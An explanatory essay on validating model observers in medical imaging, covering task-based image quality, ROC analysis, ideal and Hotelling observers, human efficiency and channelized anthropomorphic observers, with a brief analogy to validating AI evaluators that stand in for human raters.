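# Validating machine observers as stand-ins for human judgment: lessons from imaging science

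## What is a model observer, and why judge an image by a task?

A model observer is an algorithm that performs a defined task on images, such as deciding whether a scan contains a lesion. Its success rate is used to score image quality. Imaging scientists, mostly in medicine, have used model observers for decades to design scanners, study how far they can lower the radiation dose, and compare image-processing methods. Model observers stand in for readers, the people (usually radiologists) who perform the task on the images in a study.

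Reader studies are slow and expensive. In *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) simulated heart scans of 4,800 patients at five radiation doses, which gave them 24,000 three-dimensional images. They would have preferred human readers, but used a model observer because a reader study would have been tedious, slow and expensive. According to the National Academies' *IDR Team Summary 2*, one group of imaging scientists at a US conference came to a similar view, that tuning an imaging system would take more human participants than anyone is likely to pay for. Readers also vary in experience, and the same reader may give the same image different ratings on different days. An algorithm with fixed settings gives the same answer every time, but this consistency is not evidence that a reader would give that answer too.

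AI evaluation now faces the same pressures. Developers need judgments on far more model outputs than people can read, so they increasingly replace human raters with AI evaluators. An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, labels or compares the outputs or behaviour of AI systems. When the evaluator is a large language model, people also call it an LLM judge. Any such replacement raises the question of what evidence justifies trusting a machine's judgment in place of a person's, which imaging scientists have studied for much longer than AI developers have.

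### Quality for a task

*Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose* (Barrett, Myers and colleagues, 2015) starts from the premise that the only rigorous way to define the quality of a medical image is by what the image is for. This approach, called task-based assessment, requires an investigator to specify four elements. The task may be classification (is there a tumour?), estimation (how large is it?) or a mixture. The population is the collection of patients or objects being imaged, with all its variation in anatomy. The observer performs the task, and may be a radiologist, a computer program or a mathematical construct. The figure of merit is a number that measures how well the observer performs the task over that population.

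For Yu and colleagues, the task was to detect a patch of heart muscle that took up too little of a radioactive tracer. The population was a set of simulated men and women whose body shapes and tracer uptake followed clinical data. The observer was a channelized Hotelling observer, a linear algorithm that receives each image only through a small set of filters. The figure of merit was the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. An investigator also needs ground truth, the correct answer for each case, known independently of the observer under test. A biopsy can supply it, and in a simulation the investigators already know it because they placed the defect themselves.

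On this view, an image has no quality score of its own. The National Academies' summary points out that the same image may score differently for different observers with different tasks. Nuclear medicine scans, which are made from the radiation of an injected tracer, are a good example. *Medical Image Quality*, a chapter of a University of North Carolina report, describes them as notoriously noisy and blurred, but also as unmatched for certain questions about how an organ is working.

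### Why simpler measures mislead

The oldest shortcut, measuring how far a lesion stands out from the noise in a single pixel, ignores the lesion's size. Albert Rose, a physicist who studied the limits of human vision and of television cameras, laid the ground for rejecting it in 1948. Suppose a lesion brightens each pixel it covers by half the standard deviation of the noise, so that the signal-to-noise ratio per pixel is 0.5. A lesion that covers one pixel is close to invisible. If it covers 100 pixels, and the noise in each is independent, an observer can add them up. The signal then grows a hundredfold and the noise only tenfold, so the ratio for the whole lesion is 5, even though the ratio per pixel is still 0.5.

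Noise texture and blur cause further problems. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise in each pixel but blurs small lesions. *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers* reports that, for reasons like this, a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends task-based measures for computed tomography (CT) where noise texture or resolution may differ between images.

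A more recent practice is to score a processed image by its similarity to a reference image. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical difference in brightness between matching pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Both take little computation, but they average over the whole image, even though the diagnosis may depend on a small part of it.

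Yu and colleagues compared these scores with a model observer's performance on a detection task. They cut the simulated dose to 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of normal, then trained neural networks to make the noisy images resemble normal-dose ones. The networks improved RMSE and SSIM at every dose and for all four kinds of defect, but the model observer detected the defects no better than before. In some published examples the network erased a real defect, and in others it added a false one to an image of a healthy heart.

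Detection depends on the average difference between images with and without a defect, relative to the noise. The networks reduced the noise, which helps detection, but they also shrank the difference enough that the observer's signal-to-noise ratio fell. *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach* (2022), a study of the same family of nuclear scans, found the same disagreement between similarity scores and detection across a range of signal sizes and contrasts. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021), adding layers to the denoising network improved RMSE and SSIM but made detection worse. Similarity scores and task performance have also disagreed in magnetic resonance imaging.

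*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* also describes a shallow denoising network that improved the performance of a shallow neural-network observer, so denoising can help or harm depending on the combination of network, task and observer. The heart study's conclusion against similarity scores relied on a model observer, which Yu and colleagues trusted because earlier studies had matched it to human readers on heart scans at roughly an eighth to a tenth of clinical count levels. Their 5% images fall below that range, and they cite no check of the observer against readers on images processed by a neural network. The erased and invented defects are visible in the published examples, so the warning about similarity scores probably stands, but a sceptic could fairly ask for a test with human readers.

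According to *Medical Image Quality*, studies that ask experts which image they prefer often fail to predict diagnostic performance, because trained readers may respond to features of an image that have nothing to do with their ability to use it. Readers are especially likely to underrate an image that looks unfamiliar. Task-based assessment relies on how well people perform with an image rather than on their opinion of it.

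### Hits, false alarms and the area under the curve

A detection task has two classes of image, signal present and signal absent. An algorithmic observer computes one number for each image and labels the image "present" if that number is above a threshold. The true-positive fraction is the share of signal-present images labeled "present", and the false-positive fraction is the share of signal-absent images labeled "present". Lowering the threshold raises both fractions.

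The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive fraction against the false-positive fraction as the threshold varies across its range. The area under the curve (AUC) is the usual figure of merit for detection. It is 0.5 for an observer that cannot tell the classes apart, whose curve is the diagonal, and 1 for a perfect observer, whose curve runs straight up the left side and along the top.

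AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, as Hanley and McNeil explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982). Suppose three images with lesions score 4, 7 and 9, and three without score 2, 5 and 6. Pairing each lesion image with each lesion-free image gives nine pairs. The lesion image has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC estimated from these six images is 7/9, or about 0.78.

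In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) experiment, the observer sees two images, only one with the signal, and must say which one contains it. An observer that always picks the image with the higher score is correct whenever the signal image scores higher, so its proportion of correct answers equals the AUC.

We can see why the area under the ROC curve is the same quantity by dividing the area into thin vertical strips, each corresponding to a small step down in the threshold. A strip's width is the fraction of signal-absent images with scores inside that step, and its height is the fraction of signal-present images with higher scores. Width times height is therefore the chance that a random signal-absent image scores inside the step and a random signal-present image scores higher. Adding up the strips gives the chance that the signal-present image scores higher, whatever the signal-absent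 image's score. *Some proofs on ROC curves* gives the formal version. The argument holds for any shape of the two score distributions, but for human readers it assumes that they compare the images evenly, without favouring, say, the one on the left.

The detectability index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), describes the same ability on another scale. It is the distance between the observer's average scores for the two classes, in standard deviations. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and the spread is equal. Draw one score from each class and subtract. The difference has an average of d′ and, because the variances add, a standard deviation of √2. The probability that it is positive is therefore

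AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. Barrett and colleagues give an equivalent formula, and also run it backwards, so that an AUC from scores with some other distribution yields an effective index.

Raising d′ from 2 to 3 is a large improvement, but after conversion it adds only 0.06 to the AUC. On an easy task, a machine and a person will both have an AUC close to 1 even if they are quite different observers, so their similar scores are weak evidence that they are alike.

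### Where the observer draws the line

Neither AUC nor d′ depends on the threshold an observer happens to use. Psychologists call the threshold the criterion, and they call the ability to tell the classes apart sensitivity. (In medicine "sensitivity" usually means the true-positive fraction, which does change with the criterion, so the word causes a good deal of confusion.)

Suppose two observers always agree on an image's score. Scores average 0 for images without a lesion and 2 for images with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, so each observer has a d′ of 2. The lenient observer reports a lesion at any score above 0.5, the strict one only above 1.5. On 100 images with a lesion and 100 without, the lenient observer finds about 93 lesions and raises about 31 false alarms. The strict observer finds about 69 and raises about 7. They disagree on about 48 of the 200 images,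 although they extract the same information from them.

Percentage correct is also a poor guide here. Both observers are right about 81% of the time, but only because half of the images contain a lesion. If one image in a hundred contained a lesion, the strict observer would be right 93% of the time and the lenient one 69%. A study that reports only how often a machine and a reader agree cannot show whether they differ in criterion or in d′, and adjusting the threshold will correct only a difference in criterion.

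The right criterion depends on the consequences of a mistake. In Barrett and colleagues' example, a clinician screening for breast cancer may choose a low threshold if a false alarm leads only to a second test, and a higher one if it leads to unnecessary surgery. AUC does not account for these consequences. One of the groups at the National Academies conference objected to ROC analysis because it counts a missed large tumour in a dangerous place the same as any other miss. The group added that a good average may hide failure on the rare cases that matter most. Barrett and colleagues propose assigning a utility to each outcome and computing the expected total. They concede that critics have found the utilities hard to assign, and suggest varying them to see whether the ranking of imaging systems changes.

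### Two purposes

Rose's model covered simple objects against a uniform background. By 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox had worked out a general mathematical theory of signal detection, a field that owed much to radar. That same year, Tanner and Swets applied the theory to human perception. Imaging scientists later also adopted Harold Hotelling's 1931 statistical method for measuring how well two groups of measurements separate. Barrett and colleagues credit W. E. Smith and R. D. Fiete with introducing it to the study of image quality. Barrett and Myers gathered the theory into a textbook, *Foundations of Image Science*, in 2004.

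The Hotelling observer, the linear observer with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much a linear method can get out of an image. In early studies with uncorrelated noise, it also predicted human performance well. It did not match human performance on tomographic images, whose reconstruction leaves the noise in different pixels correlated. The Hotelling observer corrects for this correlation in a way that people apparently do not. Myers reproduced the human results by restricting the observer to filters that resemble those of the human visual system.

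Measuring the information in the data and predicting people's performance are thus separate purposes, and the difference can reverse a practical decision. No processing step can add information about the task to data already in hand. An ideal observer uses all the statistical information available, so denoising at best leaves its performance unchanged. A human reader falls short of the ideal observer's performance and may well do better with a cleaner image. An engineer choosing a detector has reason to care about the information it captures, but someone choosing software for a radiologist's screen needs to know what the radiologist will see.

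Each purpose needs its own validation. Validating an observer that measures information means checking mathematically that the algorithm, including the approximations that make it computable, comes close to the limit it is supposed to measure. The observer is no less valid if human readers perform far worse. An observer that predicts human performance can fall well below the limit, provided that its performance rises and falls where the readers' does. Only data from readers on the same task can establish that.

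Filters that approximate the full Hotelling observer well do not necessarily model people well. Laguerre-Gauss channels, a set of smooth filters, approximate it efficiently when the signal is symmetric and the noise has no preferred direction. But Barrett and colleagues advise against using them to model people, because they respond most strongly to uniform brightness, while the filters in successful models of human vision do not respond to it at all.

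Participants at the National Academies conference disagreed about how well models can predict human performance. One group wanted engineers to optimize systems for the actual human observer but doubted that anyone could model that observer accurately, since an expert brings tacit knowledge and facts about the patient that are not in the image. Barrett and colleagues are more confident, and cite studies in which channelized observers closely tracked human detection, in one case across radiation doses that varied by several factors of ten. Those studies concern detection tasks in which the image supplies nearly all the evidence, so they answer the group's doubt for such tasks but not for a full clinical diagnosis.

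## What is the best performance the data allow?

An image contains limited evidence about whether a lesion is present. The ideal observer uses all that evidence, so its performance is the upper limit for every other observer of the same image, human or machine. Imaging scientists calculate or approximate this limit, then measure how far human performance falls below it.

### The likelihood ratio

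Write g for an image, treated as a list of pixel values. If a lesion is present, the scanner produces exactly that image with some probability p(g | present). If there is no lesion, the probability is p(g | absent). The ideal observer's score is the likelihood ratio:

Λ(g) = p(g | present) / p(g | absent).

A pattern can be common in disease and still be weak evidence of it. Suppose one pattern appears in 50% of images with a lesion and in 40% of images without, while another appears in 20% and 2%. The likelihood ratio is 1.25 for the first pattern and 10 for the second. An observer should start by reporting the rarer pattern to find lesions with few false alarms.

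No other score can do better than the likelihood ratio. Any observer with a threshold has a list of possible images that it would label "present," and each image g on that list adds p(g | absent) to the observer's false-positive fraction and p(g | present) to its true-positive fraction. The ideal observer lists every image with a ratio above some threshold c. If a rival's list has the same false-positive fraction, then the images that appear on only one of the two lists contribute the same amount, q, to each observer's false-positive fraction. Those on only the ideal observer's list have ratios above c, so they add at least c × q to its true-positive fraction, while those on only the rival's list have ratios of c or less, so they add at most c × q. The rival therefore cannot find more lesions at that false-positive fraction. Since this holds for every threshold, the ideal observer's ROC curve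 is nowhere below the rival's, and its AUC is at least as large.

Myers shows in *Image Quality* that several other goals lead to the same score, including minimizing errors and minimizing the average loss from mistakes. The goals differ only in where they place the threshold. Taking the logarithm of the ratio does not affect performance, because it keeps the images in the same order.

The ceiling is specific to the task, the population and the data in the image. A radiologist who also knows the patient's history has more data and could exceed it.

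### The best weighted sum

Investigators rarely know the probability of every possible image, but the Hotelling observer requires only the averages and covariances of the pixel values. It is a linear observer, so it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights, w, is its template, and its score for an image g is w·g.

Let Δ be the average image with a lesion minus the average image without one. Let K be the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. (If the two classes have different covariances, K is their average.) A lesion raises the average score by w·Δ, and the variance of the score is w·Kw. The squared signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore

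SNR² = (w·Δ)² / (w·Kw).

To find the best weights, substitute u = K^½ w and v = K^−½ Δ. The expression becomes (u·v)² / (u·u). The length of u cancels, so only its direction matters, and the ratio is largest when u points the same way as v. Converting back gives

w = K⁻¹Δ and SNR² = Δ·K⁻¹Δ.

A two-pixel image shows what the inverse covariance does. Suppose a lesion adds 1 to the first pixel and nothing to the second, so that Δ = (1, 0). The noise has a variance of 1 in each pixel and a correlation of 0.6 between them. An observer that ignores the correlation uses only the first pixel and has an SNR of 1, or an AUC of about 0.76.

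Multiplying Δ by the inverse covariance gives weights of 1.5625 and −0.9375, a ratio of 1 to −0.6. The Hotelling observer thus subtracts 0.6 times the second pixel's value from the first. The second pixel contains no signal, but it shares some of the first pixel's noise. If both pixels are unusually bright, for example, shared noise is a likely explanation. The lesion still raises the score by 1, while the variance falls to 1 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.64 and the standard deviation to 0.8. The SNR is now 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the AUC is about 0.81.

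If the pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance in both classes, the Hotelling observer is the ideal observer. The logarithm of each Gaussian density contains a term that is quadratic in g. These terms are identical in the two classes, so they cancel in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, leaving the Hotelling score, Δ·K⁻¹g, plus a constant. If the covariances differ, a quadratic term remains, and no weighted sum of pixel values can reproduce it.

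The ideal observer can perform far better than the Hotelling observer. Imagine a one-pixel image with zero-mean noise of variance 1, and a lesion that is equally likely to add 3 or subtract 3. The lesion does not change the average pixel value, so the Hotelling observer performs at chance, with an AUC of 0.5. The ideal observer uses the pixel's distance from zero and has an AUC of about 0.97. In less extreme cases, the Hotelling observer still has the highest SNR of any linear observer, but not necessarily the highest AUC, as Granstedt, Zhou and Anastasio (2023) point out in *Approximating the Hotelling observer with autoencoder-learned efficient channels*.

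### How close people come

Efficiency expresses a person's performance as a share of the ceiling:

efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)².

The same formula applies to machines. In the two-pixel example, the observer that ignored the correlation had an efficiency of (1/1.25)² = 0.64. Because d′² adds up across independent images of the same case, a person with an efficiency of 25% performs as well as an ideal observer that receives only one of every four such images.

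In *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* (2023), Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues showed six people without medical training a benign and a malignant simulated lung lesion side by side and asked them to pick the malignant one. Average efficiency was 25% in the task where the malignant lesion was slightly larger, 14% where its edge was less distinct, and 30% where its interior was less uniform.

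People were most efficient at judging lesion interiors, even though they needed a far stronger difference between the lesions to reach 80% correct on that task than on size or edges. The interior task was harder because its images contained less evidence for a given strength of signal. Human scores alone would have been misleading, since they might suggest that people were bad at judging interiors. On edges, people left 86% of the evidence unused, so there is more to gain there from changing how they view the images or learn the task.

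Knowing the limit on performance also helps to explain why image processing works. When Abbey and colleagues smoothed the images most heavily, people needed 22% less contrast energy (a measure of how strongly the lesions differed) than with no smoothing, and their efficiency was about 50% higher. Smoothing cannot add evidence, so people must have been making better use of the evidence already in the images.

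Efficiency can rise even as a task becomes harder. In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014), five people looked for a faint blob in four textures of noise. When a cross marked the only place the blob could appear, average efficiency was between 35% and 59%, depending on the texture. When people had to find the blob anywhere in a search area, they needed about twice the contrast, but their efficiency was between 63% and 82%. Three of them also did a version in which half the images had no blob, and reached 78% to 92%. Removing the cross reduced the ideal observer's performance more than it reduced people's. One explanation is that people remain partly unsure where to look even with the cross, so removing it affects them less.

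The lowest efficiencies come from backgrounds made of randomly placed lumps, a common stand-in for anatomy. In *Efficiency of human and model observers for signal-detection tasks*, Park, Clarkson and colleagues (2005) measured human efficiency on lumpy backgrounds with non-Gaussian grey levels. It was no more than about 2.5% when the signal's location was known and about 41% when it was not. An efficiency of 2.5% means the ideal observer's d′ is more than six times the human observer's. With Gaussian lumpy backgrounds and a known location, efficiency was between 28% and 42%.

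In a follow-up, *Human efficiency for detecting Gaussian signals in non-Gaussian distributed lumpy backgrounds*, Park, Gallas and colleagues (2006) compared display characteristics and ways of scaling the images. They could not attribute the low efficiency to either, and concluded that the non-Gaussian backgrounds may have been the main cause. That would make sense, because the ideal observer for such backgrounds is nonlinear, and Myers notes that people are poor at nonlinear processing.

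Efficiencies from different studies are comparable only at similar levels of performance. According to *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, human d′ rises more steeply with signal energy than ideal d′, so a person who was 100% efficient at detecting a visual signal at a d′ of 3 would be only 24% efficient at a d′ of 1. Both of Abbey's studies aimed for about 80% correct, so comparisons between them mostly avoid this problem.

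Human efficiency ranges from a few per cent to about 90%, so lowering the ideal observer's performance by one fixed factor can't reproduce human performance. Predicting human performance requires other methods, such as filters that imitate human vision. AI developers likewise have to choose whether an evaluator should imitate its raters or outperform them.

### Approximating the ceiling

The covariance matrix in the two-pixel example has four entries. For a 64 by 64 pixel image it has almost 17 million, and for a 512 by 512 pixel CT slice about 69 billion. Investigators usually have to estimate these entries from sample images, and if they have fewer images than pixels, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Barrett and his co-workers called the fear of such large matrices "megalopinakophobia". The ideal observer is even harder to compute, because computing it requires the probability of whole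 images, and no one has a formula for the distribution of human anatomy.

Channels make the problem smaller because the observer receives only their outputs, each a weighted sum of the pixels. With 25 channels, the covariance matrix has 625 entries. Channels are efficient if an observer that uses only their outputs performs almost as well as one that uses the whole image.

Laguerre-Gauss channels work best for symmetric signals, so newer methods learn channels from the images. Granstedt and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs an image from them. A standard autoencoder uses much of its capacity to encode the background, so they trained theirs to reconstruct only the signal. This made the compressed numbers more useful for detection, especially with few training images.

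*Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (Zhou, 2026) solves Kw = Δ in steps to avoid inverting the large matrix. Each step computes the remaining error, Δ − Kw, and uses it as the next channel. The first channel is therefore the signal itself, and later ones add corrections for the background. In tests on simulated images of 64 by 64 pixels, 25 channels built from only 400 background images gave nearly the same AUC as the full Hotelling observer. This worked because Zhou supplied the noise covariance and had to estimate only the background covariance. Channels built from 400 noisy images without the known noise covariance did worse. Training the final observer on the channel outputs also took another 10,000 images, which reduces the advantage of needing so few images to build the channels.

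Sampling methods estimate the ideal observer's likelihood ratio directly. If the background were known exactly, the ratio would depend only on the noise and would be easy to compute. When the background is unknown, the ratio is the average of these known-background ratios over all backgrounds that could have produced the image, each weighted by its probability given that image and no lesion. Markov chain Monte Carlo can estimate this average. It starts from one candidate background, repeatedly proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects each change according to how common the new background is and how well it explains the image. After many steps, the accepted backgrounds appear roughly in proportion to their probabilities.

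Rahman, Yu and Jha (2022), in *Ideal-Observer Computation with Anthropomorphic Phantoms Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, applied the method to simulated heart scans with a database of 10,000 pairs of anatomies. The estimate took about 4 million steps to settle. They could partly check it without knowing the true answer, because the likelihood ratio must average exactly 1 over images without a lesion. Averaging weights each ratio by p(g | absent), which cancels the denominator and leaves probabilities that add up to 1. Their average was 0.913, which is close. The estimated AUC also rose as they enlarged the database, so a study with few anatomies could underestimate the best possible performance.

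Sampling requires a model to draw backgrounds from. In *Ideal Observer Computation by Use of Markov-Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhou, Villa and Anastasio (2023) replaced hand-built models with a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to produce realistic examples. They checked the results on cases with reference solutions.

Another approach is to train a neural network to classify images as "present" or "absent". With enough data and capacity, the network's output ranks images in nearly the same order as the likelihood ratio. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) describes such a network for raw magnetic resonance data, before they are reconstructed into an image. The investigators add layers until detection stops improving, then use the result as a bound for reconstruction methods. A plateau is reasonable evidence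 that the network is near the best possible performance, but it could also mean that the network needs more training data to improve.

Classifiers of this kind may need retraining for each new lesion. *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching* (Zhou, 2026) offers a way to avoid this when the lesion's shape and position are known and the lesion adds to the background. The probability of an image g with lesion s present then equals the probability of the image g − s with no lesion present. The log likelihood ratio is therefore the change in log probability, under the lesion-free distribution, as one gradually subtracts the lesion from the image.

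A denoising network can estimate this change. Zhou trains it on lesion-free images to predict the noise in each pixel, so it tends to mistake part of a real lesion for noise. At test time, the method subtracts the lesion in small steps, averages the network's noise predictions along the way, and measures how much the average resembles the lesion. In simulated lumpy backgrounds, five steps were enough for the ROC curve to nearly match that of a sampling method and rise well above the Hotelling observer's. Training took 100,000 simulated backgrounds, and the method has not yet matched this accuracy on realistic anatomy.

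All these approximations are observers of the same data, so their true AUC cannot exceed the ceiling. If one falls short, it leads us to underestimate the ceiling and overestimate people's efficiency. An approximation that clearly outperforms readers on fresh images shows that the images must contain evidence the readers missed. If it performs as badly as the readers, however, the images may be poor, or the approximation may have failed to use the same evidence.

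### Information a given observer can use

Some decisions, such as the choice of image-processing software, depend less on the best possible performance than on how much evidence the intended user can extract. In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this with V-information. V is a specified class of observers, such as all neural networks of a certain design and size.

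Each observer in the class V assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on an image is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. V-information is the uncertainty before seeing the image minus the lowest average loss that any observer in V can achieve. If half the images contain a lesion, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best observer in V always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.15 bits, so the V-information is about 0.85 bits. If that probability is only 0.5, the loss is 1 bit and the V-information is zero.

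When V includes every possible observer, V-information becomes mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the data cannot increase mutual information, just as it cannot improve the ideal observer's performance. If V is restricted, however, processing can increase V-information by putting the evidence in a form that the observers in V can use.

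Lu and colleagues tested this on brain scans with artificial lesions. They degraded the scans to resemble those from a weaker magnet, then trained a network to restore them. Restoration raised the structural similarity score from 0.43 to 0.89. In one two-class detection setting, it helped small neural-network observers, but larger ones did better with the unrestored images. The restoration had apparently discarded some evidence while making the rest easier to use. Both V-information and AUC showed this reversal, and across the balanced detection experiments the two measures were almost perfectly linearly related.

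The main advantage of V-information that Lu and colleagues report is its sensitivity on easy tasks, where it kept rising as the observers grew while AUC levelled off near its maximum. V-information also rises when an observer's confidence is better calibrated, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But some of the continued rise may not be real, because Lu and colleagues computed V-information on the training images and AUC on separate test images. A larger network can become more confident about its training images without getting better at new ones.

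The experiments also involved no human readers. To find out how much information a radiologist can use, an investigator would need a class of observers with a radiologist's limitations. A neural network with fewer layers does not necessarily make the same mistakes as a person.

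## How is a machine observer made to perform like a person?

An anthropomorphic observer is a model observer built or tuned to predict human performance. People fall short of the ideal observer by different amounts in different tasks, so designers have to make the model worse by the right amount in each condition.

Older methods remove abilities that people seem to lack, then add random error to account for the remaining difference from human performance. Newer methods train a neural network, sometimes on people's answers.

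### Leaving the noise uncorrected

The non-prewhitening matched filter (NPW) uses the average difference between images with and without a lesion, Δ, as its template. Its score for an image g is therefore Δ·g. The Hotelling observer's template is K⁻¹Δ, where K is the covariance matrix of the pixel values. Multiplying by the inverse covariance has the same effect as first "whitening" the image, so that the noise has equal variance in every pixel and no correlation between pixels, and then looking for the whitened signal. The NPW observer skips the whitening, and its detectability index is

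d′ = (Δ·Δ) / √(Δ·KΔ).

The two observers perform identically when the noise is white, but differently when it is correlated. The observer that ignored the correlation in the two-pixel example was an NPW observer, with a d′ of 1 against the Hotelling observer's 1.25. If the correlation between the pixels rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the second pixel gives more information about the noise in the first, and the Hotelling observer's d′ rises to 2.29 while the NPW observer's stays at 1. An engineer who relied on the Hotelling observer would count this as a large improvement, but human readers would gain nothing if they resemble the NPW observer.

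Investigators often calculate NPW performance from spatial frequencies. A low spatial frequency is a coarse pattern of light and dark, and a high one is a fine pattern. If S(f) is the strength of the signal at frequency f, after the scanner has blurred it, and N(f) is the power of the noise there, then

d′² = [∫ S² df]² / ∫ S² N df.

This lets an investigator measure the blur and the noise separately, then predict d′ for a lesion of any shape. But it assumes the noise is the same throughout the region, and modern CT software can break that assumption by suppressing noise more in some places than in others.

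Poludniowski, Titternes and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain*, calculated the same NPW observer both from frequencies and directly from image pixels. On one scanner, they increased noise suppression from zero to its maximum. The AUC for a 2 mm feature rose from 0.833 to 0.853 in the frequency calculation but fell from 0.838 to 0.818 in the pixel calculation. They had no reader data for that scanner, but on a second scanner, where they did, the pixel calculation agreed well with the readers and the frequency calculation exaggerated the benefit of noise suppression. Some of the NPW observer's apparent failures on modern CT images may therefore be caused by the shortcut of calculating it from frequencies.

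### Adding an eye filter

People see patterns of medium fineness best and are less sensitive to very coarse and very fine ones. The NPWE observer (the E stands for "eye") allows for this by multiplying each frequency in the image by a sensitivity, E(f), before applying the NPW method. One common form is fⁿ exp(−cf²), which starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls away again. The filter weakens the signal and the noise alike, so the formula becomes

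d′² = [∫ S²E² df]² / ∫ S²E⁴N df.

An eye filter can change how two scanners compare. Suppose a lesion has a signal strength of 1 at each of two frequencies, one low and one medium. Scanner A's noise has a power of 4 at the low frequency and 1 at the medium one, and scanner B's noise has the reverse. Without an eye filter, the NPW observer has a d′ of 0.89 on both scanners. A filter that halves the amplitude at the low frequency and leaves the medium one unchanged raises d′ to 1.12 on scanner A and lowers it to 0.62 on scanner B, because it suppresses most of A's noise but hardly any of B's.

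The Hotelling observer has a d′ of 1.12 on both scanners, so it too would rate them equal. On scanner A, the eye filter suppresses the noise exactly as much as whitening would, so the NPWE observer matches the Hotelling observer. On scanner B, the NPWE observer's efficiency relative to the Hotelling observer is only 31%. A designer wants this kind of uneven loss if human readers also find scanner B harder.

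In *Assessment of task-based image quality for abdominal CT protocols*, Viry, Aberle and colleagues (2021) used an NPWE observer to study kidney stone detection on 12 CT scanners. They measured blur at the edge of a calcium rod and noise in uniform parts of the image, and combined both with a model of the eye. The simulated stones were so bright that the AUC was close to 1 even at the lowest dose. For faint liver lesions, they used a channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) instead.

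The eye's response depends on how large a pattern appears to the viewer, so the filter also requires an assumed viewing distance. Laboratories have not settled on one filter, and a fixed filter does not always suffice. Kim, Han and Baek (2020), in *Convolutional neural network-based anthropomorphic model observer for breast cone-beam CT images*, adjusted the eye filter separately for each type of noise to match the observer's percentage correct to people's. If the filter needs a new setting for each type of noise, it describes the eye but also compensates for other differences between the observer and people, and an investigator facing a new type of noise would need new human data to set it.

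### Seeing through channels

Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to limited ranges of spatial frequency. A CHO imitates this by reducing each image to the outputs of a few frequency filters, or channels. A widely used set, the dense difference-of-Gaussians channels, defines each filter as a wide bell curve minus a narrower one:

C_j(ρ) = exp[−½(ρ/(Qσ_j))²] − exp[−½(ρ/σ_j)²], with σ_j = σ₀α^(j−1).

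Here ρ is the spatial frequency, σ_j sets the position of channel j, and Q sets its width. *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT* (Racine, Ryckx and colleagues, 2018) used the typical settings of ten channels, σ₀ = 0.005, α = 1.4 and Q = 1.67.

At a frequency of zero both curves equal 1, so every channel's response is zero and the observer cannot detect uniform brightness. Each channel responds most strongly at about 1.79 times its σ_j. Frequency is measured in cycles per pixel, so the first channel is most sensitive to patterns that repeat about every 112 pixels, and the tenth to patterns that repeat about every 5 pixels. The channels are called "dense" because they overlap heavily, with each one peaking at a frequency 40% higher than the one before. The filters are the same in all directions, so the observer also cannot use a pattern's orientation.

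The CHO falls between the NPW and Hotelling observers in how fully it corrects for correlated noise. It corrects for correlations among its ten channel outputs, but it cannot correct for noise correlations that those outputs do not capture.

The settings come from work on nuclear medicine images, which have large pixels. Lee, Han and Baek (2020), in *Human observer performance on in-plane digital breast tomosynthesis images*, note that many researchers have since applied them to breast images with much smaller pixels and found that the results correlate with human performance. This is somewhat surprising, because a filter defined in pixels covers a smaller area when the pixels are smaller, and a smaller angle at the eye unless the viewer enlarges the image or moves closer.

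*SPASHT* (2025) presents a method for enhancing nuclear heart scans made from fewer camera angles. In early tests, it uses a CHO with rotationally symmetric channels in place of physicians. To support this substitution, it relies on earlier comparisons of CHOs with people for defects at a known location.

### From images to a score

Lee and colleagues compared a CHO with ten people on simulated breast tomosynthesis, a form of X-ray imaging that reconstructs the breast in slices. The signal was a mass 1 mm across. There were six tasks, which combined two scanning angles with three ways of filtering the data. In each task, a person practised on 30 pairs of images with feedback, then picked out the image with the mass in 100 new pairs. The CHO's calculation for each task ran as follows:

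1. Convert each frequency filter into a pattern of pixel weights the size of the image.
2. Multiply each training image by each pattern and add up the results. This reduces the image to a list of ten numbers, v.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix of v for images with the mass and for images without it, and average the two matrices to get K_v. Lee and colleagues used 500 pairs of images for this.
4. Subtract the average v without the mass from the average v with it to get Δv. They used another 500 pairs here.
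5. Calculate the template, w = K_v⁻¹Δv.
6. Reduce each test image to its own v and calculate the score, w·v. They tested on 100 further pairs.
7. Compare the scores of images with and without the mass to obtain d′ or the AUC.

They repeated this with ten independent training sets and averaged the results. The test images have to be new because a template partly adapts to chance features of the training images, so testing it on those images would overstate its performance.

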